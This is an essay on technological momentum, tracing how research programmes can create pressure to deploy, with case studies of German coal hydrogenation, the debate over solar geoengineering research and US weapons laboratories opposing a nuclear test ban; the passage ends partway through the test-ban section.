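# Technological Momentum: How Research Programmes Create Pressure to Deploy What They Study

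## Technological momentum and research constituencies: the basic ideas

In the history of technology, technological momentum means the growing resistance of a technological system to change as people, organisations and capital become committed to it. The term comes from Thomas Hughes (1923–2014), an American engineer who retrained as a historian of European diplomacy. He supplied much of the vocabulary of the history of technology, according to the memorials in the Society for the History of Technology's *Thomas P. Hughes*. He set out the idea in a 1969 essay on the German chemical industry and later developed it in a history of electric power.

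Hughes meant the concept chiefly for large systems already in operation, but similar forces may act earlier, while a technology is still under study. Funded research spends money and creates jobs and institutions, and people with a stake in these may press governments or firms to use what they have been studying. Critics of research into solar geoengineering, the proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting more sunlight, now raise this worry. But research can also show why nobody should use a technology. History and experiment can partly answer which of the two effects is stronger, and under what conditions.

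### Between determinism and social construction

Technological determinism, one of two older views that frame Hughes's position, treats machines and techniques as the ultimate cause of social change. In *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, Hughes (1991) cited the medievalist Lynn White as a sophisticated example. White argued that the heavy soils of northern Europe required a plough drawn by eight oxen. Few peasants owned that many, so in his account villagers pooled their animals and land, and the medieval manor grew out of that arrangement.

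Social constructionists reverse the causation, arguing that a technology could take many forms and that the interests of the groups around it decide which form survives. Their standard example is the bicycle. In the late nineteenth century, sports cyclists, tourists, women and elderly men each brought different problems to the manufacturers, and the relative strength of those groups determined what the bicycle became.

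Hughes thought each school was right about a different period in a system's life. *Technological momentum* (1994) argues that society does most of the shaping while a system is young, but that the system increasingly shapes society once it has acquired trained people, organisations and physical plant.

Electricity supply illustrates the early period. At the start of the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities, 70 generating stations and ten different frequencies, while Chicago had a single consolidated supply from a few large stations. British engineers were as good as their American counterparts and could buy the same equipment. Hughes traced the difference to a series of Acts of Parliament, beginning in 1882, that protected parishes, vestries and counties. Local authorities could not regulate a network that extended beyond their borders, so the networks stayed small.

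Momentum builds later. *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system*, a commentary on Hughes's 1983 book *Networks of Power*, lists its sources: engineers acquire specialised knowledge and settled ways of approaching problems, manufacturers build factories for the special parts, and investors and banks have money tied up in the physical plant. Government agencies, professional societies and technical schools also contribute. Hughes had already seen the resistance this creates for inventors while writing a biography of one, Elmer Sperry. Sperry rarely found an established manufacturer willing to abandon a product line in which it had invested skill, knowledge and capital, so he often had to create a new company along with the new device.

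Hughes held that people can redirect momentum because its force comes from human commitments, which a larger force can break or turn. Sovacool, Lovell and Ting (2018), in *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, report his view that this takes something on the scale of a war, and they cite later work in which social movements and regulation, combined with technical change, had a similar effect. They call the general position "soft determinism", meaning that a mature system narrows people's choices without dictating them. They also describe how mature systems decline, using examples that include French railways and American streetcars.

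Sovacool and colleagues concede that theories in this tradition may overemphasise success and underemphasise conflict and failure. This weakness matters a good deal for research programmes. Historians of large systems mostly study systems that were built, and they seldom write this kind of history about programmes that ended in the laboratory.

### Hughes's first case: hydrogenation in Germany

The 1969 essay is about hydrogenation, the addition of hydrogen to another substance, which German chemists learned to carry out on an industrial scale at very high pressure. It centres on the firm BASF, which became part of the chemical combine IG Farben in 1925.

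BASF first built up its skills by making ammonia. Between 1909 and 1913 its chemist Carl Bosch turned Fritz Haber's laboratory synthesis into an industrial process. *Friedrich Bergius and the Rise of the German Synthetic Fuel Industry* (Stranges, 1984) reports that one team tested 2,500 substances as catalysts in about 6,500 experiments. Another team kept hot hydrogen from attacking the reactor's steel by putting one tube inside another and drilling small holes in the outer one to let the gas escape. The first plant opened at Oppau in September 1913. Ammonia became vital to the war when the British blockade cut off Chilean nitrate, the raw material for explosives and fertiliser, and BASF completed a second plant at Leuna in April 1917. By the armistice the two plants could make 620 tonnes a day.

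The military need ended with the war, but the people and the plant remained. Hughes's argument begins here, with chemists and engineers who had mastered high-pressure synthesis and looked for other uses for it. They brought out synthetic methanol in 1923 and petrol from coal in 1927. BASF's company history page *1927 / Kohlehydrierung* still presents the petrol process as the next in a series of high-pressure syntheses.

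The coal process came from outside the firm. Friedrich Bergius, a chemist in Hanover, had patented it in 1913 and was short of money for years afterwards. Because Germany had almost no petroleum, the process looked promising, but development made little progress late in the war, once the army had access to Romanian oil. By 1920 Bergius's company had used up its capital. He sold a share of the foreign rights to a subsidiary of Royal Dutch Shell, then became worried about foreign control, and in May 1925 BASF bought what Stranges calls a controlling interest in the international company for 2.85 million marks. By then Bergius's group had tested more than two hundred kinds of coal. The process worked, but it produced too little petrol and the quality was poor.

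Bosch wanted full-scale production, and he overrode several of the firm's executive directors, who objected to the cost, in what Stranges calls a "personal crusade". In June 1926 he decided to build a large plant at Leuna. The research director, Matthias Pier, split the process into two stages and found catalysts that the sulphur in coal did not poison. The first tank car of coal petrol left Leuna in 1927. Bosch's commitment also led Germany to back Bergius's method over a rival, the Fischer–Tropsch synthesis.

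The petrol cost 190 marks a tonne, according to Stranges, more than double the price of imports. In April 1930 the government raised the duty on imported oil from 77.40 to 129 marks a tonne, according to the handbook *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis*. The increase helped but did not close the gap. At the trial of IG Farben's managers before the Nuernberg Military Tribunal after the Second World War, a prosecutor put the firm's losses on hydrogenation up to December 1933 at more than 300 million marks, about half its nominal capital. The defendant Heinrich Bütefisch disputed the figure, saying that roughly half of it was the cost of experiments and that income from patents ought to count against the rest.

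In 1932, before Hitler took office, representatives of the firm asked him to stop the Nazi press from attacking it, according to the trial record in the Mazal Library. The new government had its own reasons to want petrol made from coal: it wanted to create jobs, save foreign currency and, above all, become self-sufficient in war materials.

Carl Krauch, a senior IG Farben executive and another of the defendants, described the bargaining to the Nuernberg Military Tribunal. Gottfried Feder, a Nazi state secretary, asked whether the firm could make more petrol. Krauch replied that it had limited Leuna to 100,000 tonnes for financial reasons, and that a larger output would carry a large financial risk. The firm then proposed a profit guarantee, which Krauch described as equal to the development costs. (Counsel dated these talks to November 1932. Feder became a state secretary only in 1933, so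 they probably took place later.)

IG Farben and the state signed a contract on 14 December 1933. The firm agreed to expand Leuna to 350,000 tonnes a year, and the state guaranteed the price and sales. The firm had to hand back profits above the guaranteed level, and by Bütefisch's account it returned about 91 million marks over ten years.

The history up to 1927 fits Hughes's account rather well. The push for coal petrol came from people inside the firm who knew how to work at high pressure, and they prevailed over colleagues who objected on financial grounds. The bargain of 1933 fits less neatly, because by then IG Farben was holding production down and the state was asking for more. Stranges gives Leuna's capacity in 1931 as 300,000 tonnes, which, if Krauch's figure is also right, means that the firm was leaving two thirds of its plant idle. According to other testimony to the Nuernberg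 Military Tribunal, IG Farben accepted Bosch's suggestion to expand Leuna only to a certain point and to license the process to other companies for the rest. Men on trial for helping Hitler had every reason to present themselves as reluctant, but the firm's losses were real, and one would expect them to make it cautious.

The historian Peter Hayes, in *Carl Bosch and Carl Krauch*, calls Hughes's essay "excellent and path-breaking" but says that his own later book on IG Farben supersedes it. In Hayes's account, Bosch opposed the Nazis but still laid the basis for their use of the industry. Hayes also gives pressure from the state a large role. In *Corporate Freedom of Action in Nazi Germany*, Hayes (2008) describes an economy that combined guaranteed profits with threats. In 1934, for instance, the government compelled unwilling companies to finance Brabag, a new producer of petrol from brown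 coal.

The most defensible reading is that research and development gave the Nazi regime an industry it could order to grow, and that its wish for self-sufficiency largely explains why it did so. Neither was enough alone. *Fischer-Tropsch Synthesis, Catalysts and Catalysis* suggests that the young industry might have collapsed without its special relation to the government. But a dictatorship was not essential. In Britain, Imperial Chemical Industries took up the same process after government laboratories had studied it, and by October 1935 had a plant making 100,000 tonnes of petrol a year.

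The German industry peaked in 1944, when twelve plants made over three million tonnes of synthetic petroleum. It lost its momentum, much as Hughes's theory would lead one to expect, when the Allies prohibited coal hydrogenation in 1945. By the time the West German government lifted the ban in 1951, the plants in West Germany were refining natural petroleum with much of the same equipment. According to evidence Hayes cites, IG Farben had still not recovered its costs when the war ended.

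### What the terms mean

A *research constituency* consists of the people and organisations whose income, careers or standing depend on a line of research continuing. Bergius and the 150 men he employed at the Rheinau works belonged to one.

*Sunk cost* is money or effort that has been spent and cannot be recovered, so it should not by itself affect the next decision. If a town has spent ten million on half a bridge and needs five million more to finish it, it should ask only whether a finished bridge is worth five million, since the ten million is gone either way. Psychologists have found in experiments that people often let sunk costs influence them anyway. But appealing to past spending is not always a mistake. When IG Farben asked for a guarantee to match its development costs, it was trying to recover money that was not yet sunk, because a contract could still repay it.

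*Lock-in* is a state in which a technology is so entrenched that replacing or abandoning it has become very costly. The essay *Momentum* gives the private car in the United States as an example. Americans built remote suburbs around the car and dismantled their public transport, and the dense cities that buses and trolleys once served well no longer exist.

*Deployment* means putting a technology into operational service, as opposed to researching or developing it. Regular sales of petrol from Leuna were deployment, unlike Bergius's trial runs at Rheinau. A weapon is deployed once it is with the armed forces and ready for use, even if no one ever fires it.

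A *disqualifying finding* is a research result serious enough that a well-informed decision-maker would not deploy the technology. For example, a trial might show that a new painkiller destroys patients' livers. Whether other results are disqualifying depends on the decision-maker's goals. If petrol made from coal cost twice the import price, a company selling on an open market would reject it, but a government expecting a blockade could still order more.

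### Research, development and use

People who want their research programme to continue do not necessarily want the technology used, and the German case shows why each claim needs separate evidence. For years Bergius mainly wanted money to continue experimenting, and he took it from a refining company, Shell and BASF in turn. Bosch and Pier wanted development, which means building a working version at full scale and removing its faults. By 1933 the government was the party most eager for large-scale use, while the firm that owned the process would expand only if somebody else carried the risk.

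A constituency may want any one of these without the others. Researchers can spend decades studying a technology that nobody deploys, and some may fear its deployment more than outsiders do. Engineers may care about a successful full-scale test but have no strong view on what happens afterwards. A laboratory that lobbies for a larger budget therefore shows little beyond a wish for more research. Moving from research to deployment requires a further motive, such as a larger production budget or the wish to see years of work vindicated, and usually an ally with the power to decide.

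The case of hydrogenation barely tests the opposite effect. Its researchers found that the process was expensive, but they found no hidden danger that would have given a willing government reason to stop. A harder test would be a programme whose scientists discovered a serious fault while their jobs depended on the work continuing. It would show whether they reported the fault and whether anyone with the power to halt deployment acted on it.

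## The theory: how research could lead to unwise deployment

The worry that research leads to unwise use has been examined most carefully in the debate over solar geoengineering. Philosophers in this debate usually discuss stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would spread fine reflective particles high in the atmosphere. This might cool the planet quickly, but it might also disturb the monsoons or damage the ozone layer, and it would not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. Nobody knows how large the side effects would be, which is the usual argument for research.

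In 2006 Ralph Cicerone, then president of the US National Academy of Sciences, argued that scientists should study and publish freely, so that bad proposals would fail under criticism, while observing a moratorium on testing and deployment. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil*, doubted that anyone could keep research separate from testing and deployment. He wrote that in our culture "big projects that are started tend to get done", and he called this tendency institutional momentum. Critics of geoengineering now use the term for the claim that a research programme pushes its own institutions toward deployment whatever the research finds. This claim goes further than Hughes did, since the systems he described gained most of their momentum after they were in use.

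Philosophers class this worry as a "slippery-slope argument", a label that also covers different kinds of reasoning. In a logical slippery slope, a person who accepts one practice has no consistent ground for rejecting the next. The geoengineering slope is causal, as Andow (2023) points out in *Slippery slope arguments as precautionary arguments*. It is a prediction about what people and institutions will do once a programme exists, so historical and experimental evidence can count for or against it. Critics also fear that research will weaken efforts to cut emissions, which Stelzer and Schäfer treat as a slope of its own in *The Slippery Slope(s) in Climate Engineering Research*. That is a separate question, because weaker efforts would do damage even if nobody ever deployed geoengineering.

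### The routes from research to use

The philosopher Dale Jamieson made an early version of the argument in *Ethics and Intentional Climate Change* (1996). He thought that studies should go ahead because geoengineering might one day be the lesser of two evils, but he described his enthusiasm as lukewarm. His most serious reservation was that research often turns into development without anybody making a clear-headed decision.

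His explanation was partly cultural. People in modern societies tend to assume that if something can be done it should be done, and they dismiss objectors as Luddites trying to hold back progress. The burden of proof then falls on whoever wants to leave a working technology unused.

This is the hardest of the proposed routes to test, because people mostly adopt technologies for their usefulness, which explains the adoption without any cultural imperative. Better evidence would be a technology that people deployed after the reason for it had gone, or meeting minutes in which officials gave feasibility as the reason to proceed. A long list of workable inventions that nobody took up would count against the idea.

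Jamieson's other explanation was the research constituency, which he thought was well documented in medicine. (He had earlier written about the artificial heart.) A programme creates a community of researchers who act as an interest group for the technology they study. The officials who must judge these researchers' claims also depend on them for information, and find it hard to resist a confident forecast from the only people who understand the subject. By the time anyone examines the social and ethical problems, there may already be a commitment to the technology.

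The law professor Albert Lin (2016), in *The Missing Pieces of Geoengineering Research Governance*, reports the same fear from within the field. In 2011 the Solar Radiation Management Governance Initiative, a partnership that included Britain's Royal Society, warned that even basic and safe research could build up a scientific lobby for development and eventual use. Neither the initiative nor Lin claimed that anyone had observed this.

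Confirming the theory would take evidence that researchers asked for deployment and that officials changed their minds as a result. Requests for more research money, like those Bergius made for years, would not be enough. It would also help to know what equally expert people with no stake in the programme thought at the time, since researchers may favour a technology simply because it is good.

Gardiner argued that sunk costs and institutions also create pressure to continue. People like to justify what they have already spent, so a half-finished project has defenders that a proposal lacks. Large projects also usually create organisations whose mission is to promote them. He concluded that the best time to stop a project is sometimes before anyone has spent the money or founded the institutions.

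These two routes would leave different evidence. If sunk costs matter in themselves, then of two projects with the same remaining cost and the same prospects, managers will tend to finish the one on which they have already spent more. An experimenter can test this directly, but it is difficult to test in real projects, because a project that has absorbed a lot of money is usually closer to completion, and finishing it may be the sensible choice. Institutional momentum is easiest to see when an organisation's original purpose disappears. If, instead of closing, the organisation finds a new purpose for the same staff and equipment, as BASF's high-pressure chemists did after 1918, it has shown some momentum, although the new purpose may be a good one.

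Tang (2023), in *The Slippery Slopes of Climate Engineering Research*, sorted such mechanisms into five groups, complaining that other writers had listed them without much order or detail. Research can improve a technology's price and performance and create sunk-cost bias; it can make the technology seem normal and legitimate; it can alter who holds power; it can generate hype; and it can advance development by small increments. Each is a feedback loop in which a little progress makes further progress easier. Tang claims only that the future is too uncertain to rule these loops out, not that any of them is likely.

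The first group combines falling costs with sunk costs, which should be treated differently. If research halves the cost of a technology, governments have a good reason to reconsider it, but the money they have already spent is not a reason to do so. Falling costs become a problem when the price is easy to measure and the side effects are not, because the technology then appears to be improving while its main drawback remains unexamined. Evidence of this would be cases in which orders rose as the price fell, even though a known safety question was still open.

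Normalisation works by changing opinion. An idea that once seemed outrageous turns up in journals, then in official scenarios, and after some years a politician can propose it without embarrassment. Carbon dioxide removal, or taking the gas back out of the air, may be an example. *From Taboo to Assumed* (Hassan and Peterson, 2026) describes how it went from being not quite respectable to being an accepted part of climate policy before the rules for it were ready. But it is hard to tell from the change in attitudes alone whether research made people careless or gave them good grounds to change their minds. Surveys could better distinguish the two by telling some respondents about a research programme and giving others the same facts without mentioning the programme.

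Power and hype are closer to what Jamieson had in mind. A programme may give its leaders seats on advisory committees, or give firms patents that are valuable only if the technology is used. A historian could check who sat on the decision-making bodies before and after the programme began, and how they voted. Hype begins with overly optimistic forecasts. They attract money, the money produces some results, and the results seem to confirm the forecasts. If this is happening, funding should follow promises more closely than results, and forecasts should repeatedly be too optimistic.

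Incremental development can lead to unwise deployment without anyone having a bad motive. A committee approves a computer study, then a laboratory test, then a small outdoor release, and compares each step only with the one before. Each decision may be reasonable, yet no one has decided whether the sequence should lead to deployment. The committees' records ought to show whether members discussed the final use and how often they refused the next step.

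Research could also lead to unwise deployment without a research constituency, because published results are available to everyone, including outsiders who do not share the researchers' scruples. Gardiner asked what would stop a rogue scientist or government from using them. O'Loughlin and Visioni, in *When Are Small-Scale Field Experiments in Solar Geoengineering Worth Pursuing*, quote a 2025 letter to *The Guardian* in which the climate scientists Raymond Pierrehumbert and Michael Mann made a similar point, that even small trials might develop a technology that some other leader would use on a large scale. This risk would remain even if the researchers were entirely honest and campaigned against deployment.

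### A slope and a lock-in are different things

Tang distinguishes the slippery slope from lock-in, though writers often conflate them. The slope is a process, and lock-in is a state that the process may or may not reach. A country could slide carelessly into using a technology and then give it up a year later with little difficulty. It could also adopt one after careful debate and find twenty years later that it could no longer manage without it.

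Stratospheric aerosols might lead to lock-in of the second kind. The particles fall out of the air, so somebody has to keep replacing them. If greenhouse gases kept accumulating in the meantime, a sudden stop would quickly bring back the warming that the particles had offset. Even a well-considered decision to start would therefore be hard to reverse.

Economists developed the idea of lock-in to explain how an inferior product could dominate a market. A small early lead attracts more users, which lowers costs and adds experience, so the lead grows. Lin thinks two forms of lock-in could appear while a technology is still under study. One is social, as scientists and firms acquire an interest in the work continuing. The other is cognitive, as the way experts first frame a problem narrows what they consider. He was concerned, for instance, that stratospheric aerosols received far more attention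 than other forms of geoengineering.

Lin also concedes that some lock-in is unavoidable, because no technology becomes established without large commitments. The problem is that harmful effects often come to light only after people have made those commitments, when acting on the discovery has become expensive. Rose Cairns (2014), reviewing the literature on lock-in, describes technologies so entangled with their surroundings that they resist change even when there is evidence of harm. This is the worst case for a research programme, because researchers would find the fault and their discovery would make no difference.

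McKinnon (2018) argues in *Sleepwalking into lock-in* that if research today locks a later generation into solar geoengineering, those who allowed it may have wronged future people by recklessly endangering them without giving them a say. But she does not think lock-in is inevitable, because the research is at an early stage, when the mechanisms of lock-in could begin to operate but people could still slow or stop them.

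Tang concludes, more surprisingly, that some early lock-in is preferable to feedback loops that nobody controls. This is easiest to accept when people have chosen what gets locked in, such as a treaty or a set of rules. A firm ban is also hard to reverse, and its supporters see that as an advantage.

### Callies's two objections

The philosopher Daniel Callies (2019), in *Researching at the Top of a Slippery Slope*, put the argument into premises so that he could see which of them failed. The version he takes most seriously is this:

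1. Research into stratospheric aerosol injection will lead to its deployment.
2. There are decisive moral reasons against deploying it.
3. Therefore nobody ought to research it.

The conclusion follows only if the moral reasons against deployment are decisive, meaning that they outweigh all the reasons in favour. Callies agrees that there are serious moral reasons against deployment, but that is not enough to rule it out, because people often have serious reasons both for and against the same act. A surgeon, for example, has a serious reason not to cut a patient open, but sometimes operates anyway.

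Callies doubts that anyone can know this yet. He accepts that the case against using aerosols now is decisive, given how little anyone understands their effects. Whether it would still be decisive in fifty years depends on how bad climate change has become and how the aerosols would affect rainfall. Research may be the only way to find out their effect on rainfall.

He has two objections to the first premise. First, research often does not lead even to development. Most drug candidates fail, some of them because regulators judge them unsafe. Second, development does not always lead to deployment. By Callies's account, South Africa worked on nuclear weapons for a couple of decades and made a working bomb, then abandoned the programme and dismantled what it had built, despite the costs it had already sunk.

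These examples show that research does not have to lead to deployment. They are much less useful for judging how often it does, or what happens when research uncovers a fault.

A drug company that finds liver damage in a trial cannot just decide to sell the product, because a regulator with no stake in the drug can refuse to approve it. The company also has other candidate drugs to turn to. The high failure rate therefore reflects a system designed to stop bad products, and Callies himself points to the role of the regulatory agencies. When he wrote, no regulatory body oversaw geoengineering research, so that field might behave quite differently.

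South Africa's government reversed course after completing a bomb, and Callies credits the reversal to political action. In his account, no research result, such as the discovery of a defect in the bomb, prompted the decision. The case shows that political leaders can overcome momentum, as Hughes also believed, but not that they will do so because scientists have brought them bad news. It is also a single case, and we would need to know how many other countries completed a bomb and kept it.

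Callies acknowledges that drugs, bombs and climate technologies differ a good deal, but he still thinks research could gain momentum and lead to unjustified use. He wants institutions that can halt research, require outside approval before each new stage, and give the public a formal role.

### Andow's reply

James Andow accepts that Callies's criticisms work against the argument as Callies states it, but thinks Callies has picked an uncharitable version. Jamieson did write of technologies developing a life of their own that leads "inexorably" to deployment. That word is hard to defend if taken literally, but Jamieson almost certainly did not mean it that way, since he recommended in the same article that research continue.

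Andow thinks we should worry about a process that decides on deployment without being sensitive enough to the moral objections. Supporters of research hope that it will reveal the dangers and that everyone will then take them into account. Andow says this hope could fail because the programme never gathers the right information or because the people in charge do not give it proper weight. Either failure is possible even if deployment is unlikely.

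He then rebuilds the argument on a precautionary principle, the rule that people need not wait for proof of a catastrophe before guarding against it:

1. There is a credible threat that a serious and unregulated research programme would acquire institutional momentum, so that those deciding on deployment would give too little weight to strong moral objections, with catastrophic results.
2. The right response to a credible threat of catastrophe is to take precautions, which can include not doing whatever poses the threat.
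3. So nobody should establish such a programme unless regulation can effectively counter the momentum.

This changes what evidence the argument needs. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, reported in 2022 that there was "low agreement" on whether research would create a slippery slope. Andow replies that the panel assessed the wrong question. Experts can all regard something as a credible threat while disagreeing about whether it will happen.

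He also explains why critics speak of a slope. People use the phrase "slippery slope" when the chain from act to harm runs through many other people's choices and the outcome is far from certain. As the philosopher Hugh LaFollette observed, nobody would call dropping a Ming vase the first step on a slippery slope to breaking it. LaFollette thought that when the outcome is this uncertain, one should abandon the metaphor and weigh the costs and benefits. Andow answers that a precautionary principle is already a considered view about how to act when nobody can estimate those costs and benefits.

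Andow's version is clearly better than the one Callies attacked, and the examples of drugs and the bomb no longer refute it. Its weakness is that he does not say how likely a threat must be to count as "credible". Nobody can show that a harm is impossible if it depends on future politicians behaving badly, and one could imagine such a harm arising from research on almost anything. Andow leaves open whether this threat is credible, saying only that much will depend on the kind of research.

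### Precaution against ignorance

Precaution can also count in favour of research. Edward Parson, a legal scholar who supports a research programme, argues in Legal Planet's *Arguments over Solar Geoengineering Research* that stopping research now does not guarantee that nobody will ever use the technology. A government facing terrible heat in 2060 might spray particles anyway, knowing less about their effects. The opponents of research would then have made the outcome they feared more dangerous. Daniel Bodansky and Andy Parker make the same argument in Issues in Science and Technology's *Research on Solar Climate Intervention Is the Best Defense Against Moral Hazard*.

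Parson would allow extreme precaution only if an activity carries a significant risk of severe harm, the risk can't be reduced except by giving up the activity, and there is good reason to be confident that the alternative is acceptable. He thinks research on solar geoengineering meets none of these conditions. Its failure to meet the third most weakens the case for a ban, because the alternative is a warming world in which other measures may fall short.

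Gardiner had already suggested an answer to part of this. The argument for preparing assumes that preparing does not affect the chance of the emergency. If politicians treat a research programme as a reason to delay cutting emissions, the programme helps cause the crisis it was meant to prepare for. There are also other ways to help the people of 2060, such as planning now for a rapid expansion of clean energy. These are fair points, but they do not show that ignorance would be safer if the crisis came anyway.

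The two sides are closer on policy than their arguments suggest. Andow's conclusion permits a programme with effective regulation. Parson supports limits on the size of experiments, disclosure of aims and results, and fixed dates at which reviewers could tighten the rules or end the programme. A reply to Bodansky and Parker, in *Issues in Science and Technology*'s *Solar Climate Intervention*, calls the choice between extending and constraining research a false one. The two sides still disagree about timing. A precautionary critic wants proof that the regulation works before the programme begins. Parson objects that some rules opponents demand, such as a binding international system agreed in advance, would take so long and cost so much that they would amount to a ban.

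This disagreement depends on how much more likely harmful deployment is if research goes ahead than if it does not, and neither side has quantified that difference.

### A worked illustration

This illustration is original to this reference, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a technology has a hidden fault whose discovery would be a disqualifying finding. The illustration depends on four quantities.

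- *b* is the chance that somebody deploys the technology if nobody researches it.
- *a* is the chance that somebody deploys it after research, provided that no finding stops them.
- *d* is the chance that the research detects the fault.
- *s* is the *responsiveness*, the chance that a disqualifying finding, once made, actually stops deployment.

Research stops the technology when it detects the fault and the finding then takes effect, which has a chance of *d* times *s*. Otherwise deployment goes ahead with chance *a*. The chance of harmful deployment with research is therefore *a*(1 − *ds*), and research makes harmful deployment less likely when

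*a*(1 − *ds*) < *b*.

Suppose that *b* is 0.10 and *a* is 0.30, so that momentum triples the chance of deployment, and that *d* is 0.8. If responsiveness is 0.9, the chance of harmful deployment with research is 0.30 × (1 − 0.72), or 0.084, which is slightly below the 0.10 without research. If responsiveness is 0.5, the chance is 0.30 × (1 − 0.40), or 0.18, which is nearly double the 0.10 without research, even though the scientists are just as good at finding the fault.

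The break-even point, at which research neither raises nor lowers the danger, depends heavily on the strength of the momentum. With *b* still at 0.10 and *d* at 0.8, it moves as follows:

| Chance of deployment after research if no finding stops it (*a*) | Responsiveness needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.42 |
| 0.20 | 0.63 |
| 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 |

In the last row, even perfect responsiveness only brings the danger back to what it would have been without research, because the scientists miss one fault in five. At the other extreme, if research adds nothing to the chance of deployment, any finding that might be heeded is a gain.

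Different kinds of research change different quantities. O'Loughlin and Visioni distinguish scientific experiments, which reduce a particular uncertainty in climate models, from feasibility tests, such as finding out whether an aircraft can carry its load high enough. Experiments mainly raise the chance of detecting a fault, while feasibility tests mainly make deployment easier. O'Loughlin and Visioni admit that the boundary is fuzzy, since a test of whether a nozzle can produce droplets of the right size may do both. Lin raises the harder problem that the most informative test of stratospheric aerosols' effects, and perhaps the only reliable one, may be long-term deployment at full scale. If so, the chance of detecting some faults beforehand is low, and responsiveness can do little about undetected faults.

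Callies's two examples concern different terms in the formula. A drug regulator raises *s*, because it can act on a bad result whatever the company wants. South Africa's decision concerns *a*, because politics there stopped a technology without any disqualifying finding. Both examples give reason to doubt that deployment is inevitable, but only the first concerns how people respond to bad results.

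The model leaves out many things, including the benefits of a good technology. Suppose the technology is as likely to be good as harmful, and research never condemns a good one by mistake. With the less favourable numbers above, research raises the chance of deploying a harmful technology by 0.08 (from 0.10 to 0.18) and a good one by 0.20 (from 0.10 to 0.30). On average, the research is then worth doing unless the harm is more than 2.5 times the benefit. Someone who fears a catastrophe will think the harm is that large, but someone thinking of an ordinary medicine probably will not.

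The model also treats every harmful deployment as equally bad. If Parson is right, a government that deploys without research will do more damage than one that deploys with it, so research could be worthwhile even if it made deployment somewhat more likely. The model leaves out the cost of research, and Jamieson pointed out that money spent on research can't be spent on preventing climate change.

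The four quantities are probably not independent. A research constituency strong enough to raise *a* may also lower *d*, by steering money away from studies that might find problems, and lower *s*, by disputing the problems that are found. Responsiveness probably also falls with time. A fault discovered in a programme's second year threatens the work of a few scientists, but the same fault discovered after the factories are built threatens many more people, some of whom will have a say in whether anyone acts on it.

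## Archives and testimony: the nuclear weapons laboratories and the test ban

For about forty years, American presidents tried, with varying conviction, to end nuclear test explosions, and weapons designers mostly advised them not to. The debate is recorded in minutes, letters and congressional testimony, much of it once secret but now public, so historians can compare what the designers later said about their influence with what officials wrote down.

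Two laboratories, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California, designed all American nuclear weapons (Federation of American Scientists, 1978). A third, Sandia, designed the electronic controls. Major General William Hoover, who directed the Energy Department's Office of Military Application, told a House subcommittee in the early 1980s that about 35,000 people worked in the much larger industry around the laboratories. He compared it to a corporation and invited the members to think of themselves as its board of directors. He wanted more underground tests and about 15 per cent more research and development staff than a couple of years before.

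Hugh DeWitt, a physicist who had worked at Livermore for 26 years and supported a test ban, quoted this testimony in *Debate on a comprehensive* (1983). He added that Livermore alone had over 7,000 employees and a proposed 1984 budget of $584 million. He did not expect people whose livelihoods depended on weapons work to stay neutral about a treaty that would curtail it.

A comprehensive test ban threatened research more directly than deployment. The test explosions were experiments, and the armed forces had already deployed thousands of weapons that a ban would not have affected. The case therefore mainly shows whether a research constituency can keep its work going against a president's wishes. It also bears on deployment, because designers were unwilling to put a basically new warhead into service without testing it.

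### From Eisenhower to the treaty of 1963

In 1957 the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the founders of Livermore, met President Eisenhower to argue against a moratorium on testing. By DeWitt's account, they told him that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing in secret, and that the United States had to keep testing to develop "clean" bombs, free of fallout. They expected to have such bombs within seven years, but nobody had built one by 1983.

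Eisenhower also listened to other scientists. Goodpaster (1957), in *Memorandum of a Conference With the President*, recorded a meeting that October at which the physicist Isidor Rabi said that his group wanted the government to study a halt to testing, though it was not yet recommending one. The next year Eisenhower opened negotiations with Moscow and London and suspended American tests, so the lobbying of 1957 succeeded only briefly.

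Teller kept trying, and in December 1958 he called on Lewis Strauss, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that then ran the weapons programme. According to the *Memorandum for the Files of Lewis L. Strauss* (1958), Teller was convinced that the Geneva talks would end in an agreement very harmful to the United States. He blamed the American scientists on the delegation, who he thought had misjudged how easy it was to detect an underground test.

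The laboratories then studied how a country might hide a nuclear test. An explosion in a large cavity shakes the surrounding rock less than one packed tightly into the rock, so distant seismometers record a much weaker signal. One study suggested that a 300-kiloton bomb might look like a one-kiloton bomb. (The Hiroshima bomb was about 15 kilotons.) There were also arguments about tests in space, perhaps on the far side of the Sun.

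Both sides accepted that cavities muffle explosions, but estimates of how much shrank over time. By 1983 Milo Nordyke, who headed treaty verification at Livermore, was suggesting that a 10-kiloton explosion might look like one of 0.2 kilotons, a reduction by a factor of 50 instead of 300. The seismologists Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden, who worked outside the laboratories, thought that with 15 monitoring stations on Soviet territory, no one could hide an explosion there larger than two or three kilotons.

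Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted a complete ban, according to Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, whose book DeWitt relied on. The treaty their foreign ministers signed on 5 August 1963 outlawed tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water (National Security Archive, 2013) but left underground testing legal. DeWitt concluded that the laboratories had prevailed. Burr (2010), in *The Test Ban Challenge*, a collection of declassified documents, attributes the outcome to disagreements with Moscow over verification. Both explanations can be right, since the laboratories' studies helped make verification such a large problem, but Soviet resistance to inspection was a separate cause.

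The treaty also came with promises called safeguards, including an active programme of underground tests, support for the weapons laboratories and readiness to resume other kinds of testing. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980) shows that the country's senior military officers were still checking in 1977 whether the safeguards were being met. They judged support for the laboratories only marginally adequate and asked for more money. The first treaty to restrict the laboratories' experiments thus also gave them a continuing claim on the budget.

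### The laboratories' case

The next limit came in 1974, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. Three years later, the Senate held hearings on that agreement while President Carter was already seeking a complete ban. The two laboratory directors, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos and Roger Batzel of Livermore, set out their position in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Threshold Test Ban and Peaceful Nuclear Explosion Treaties* (1977).

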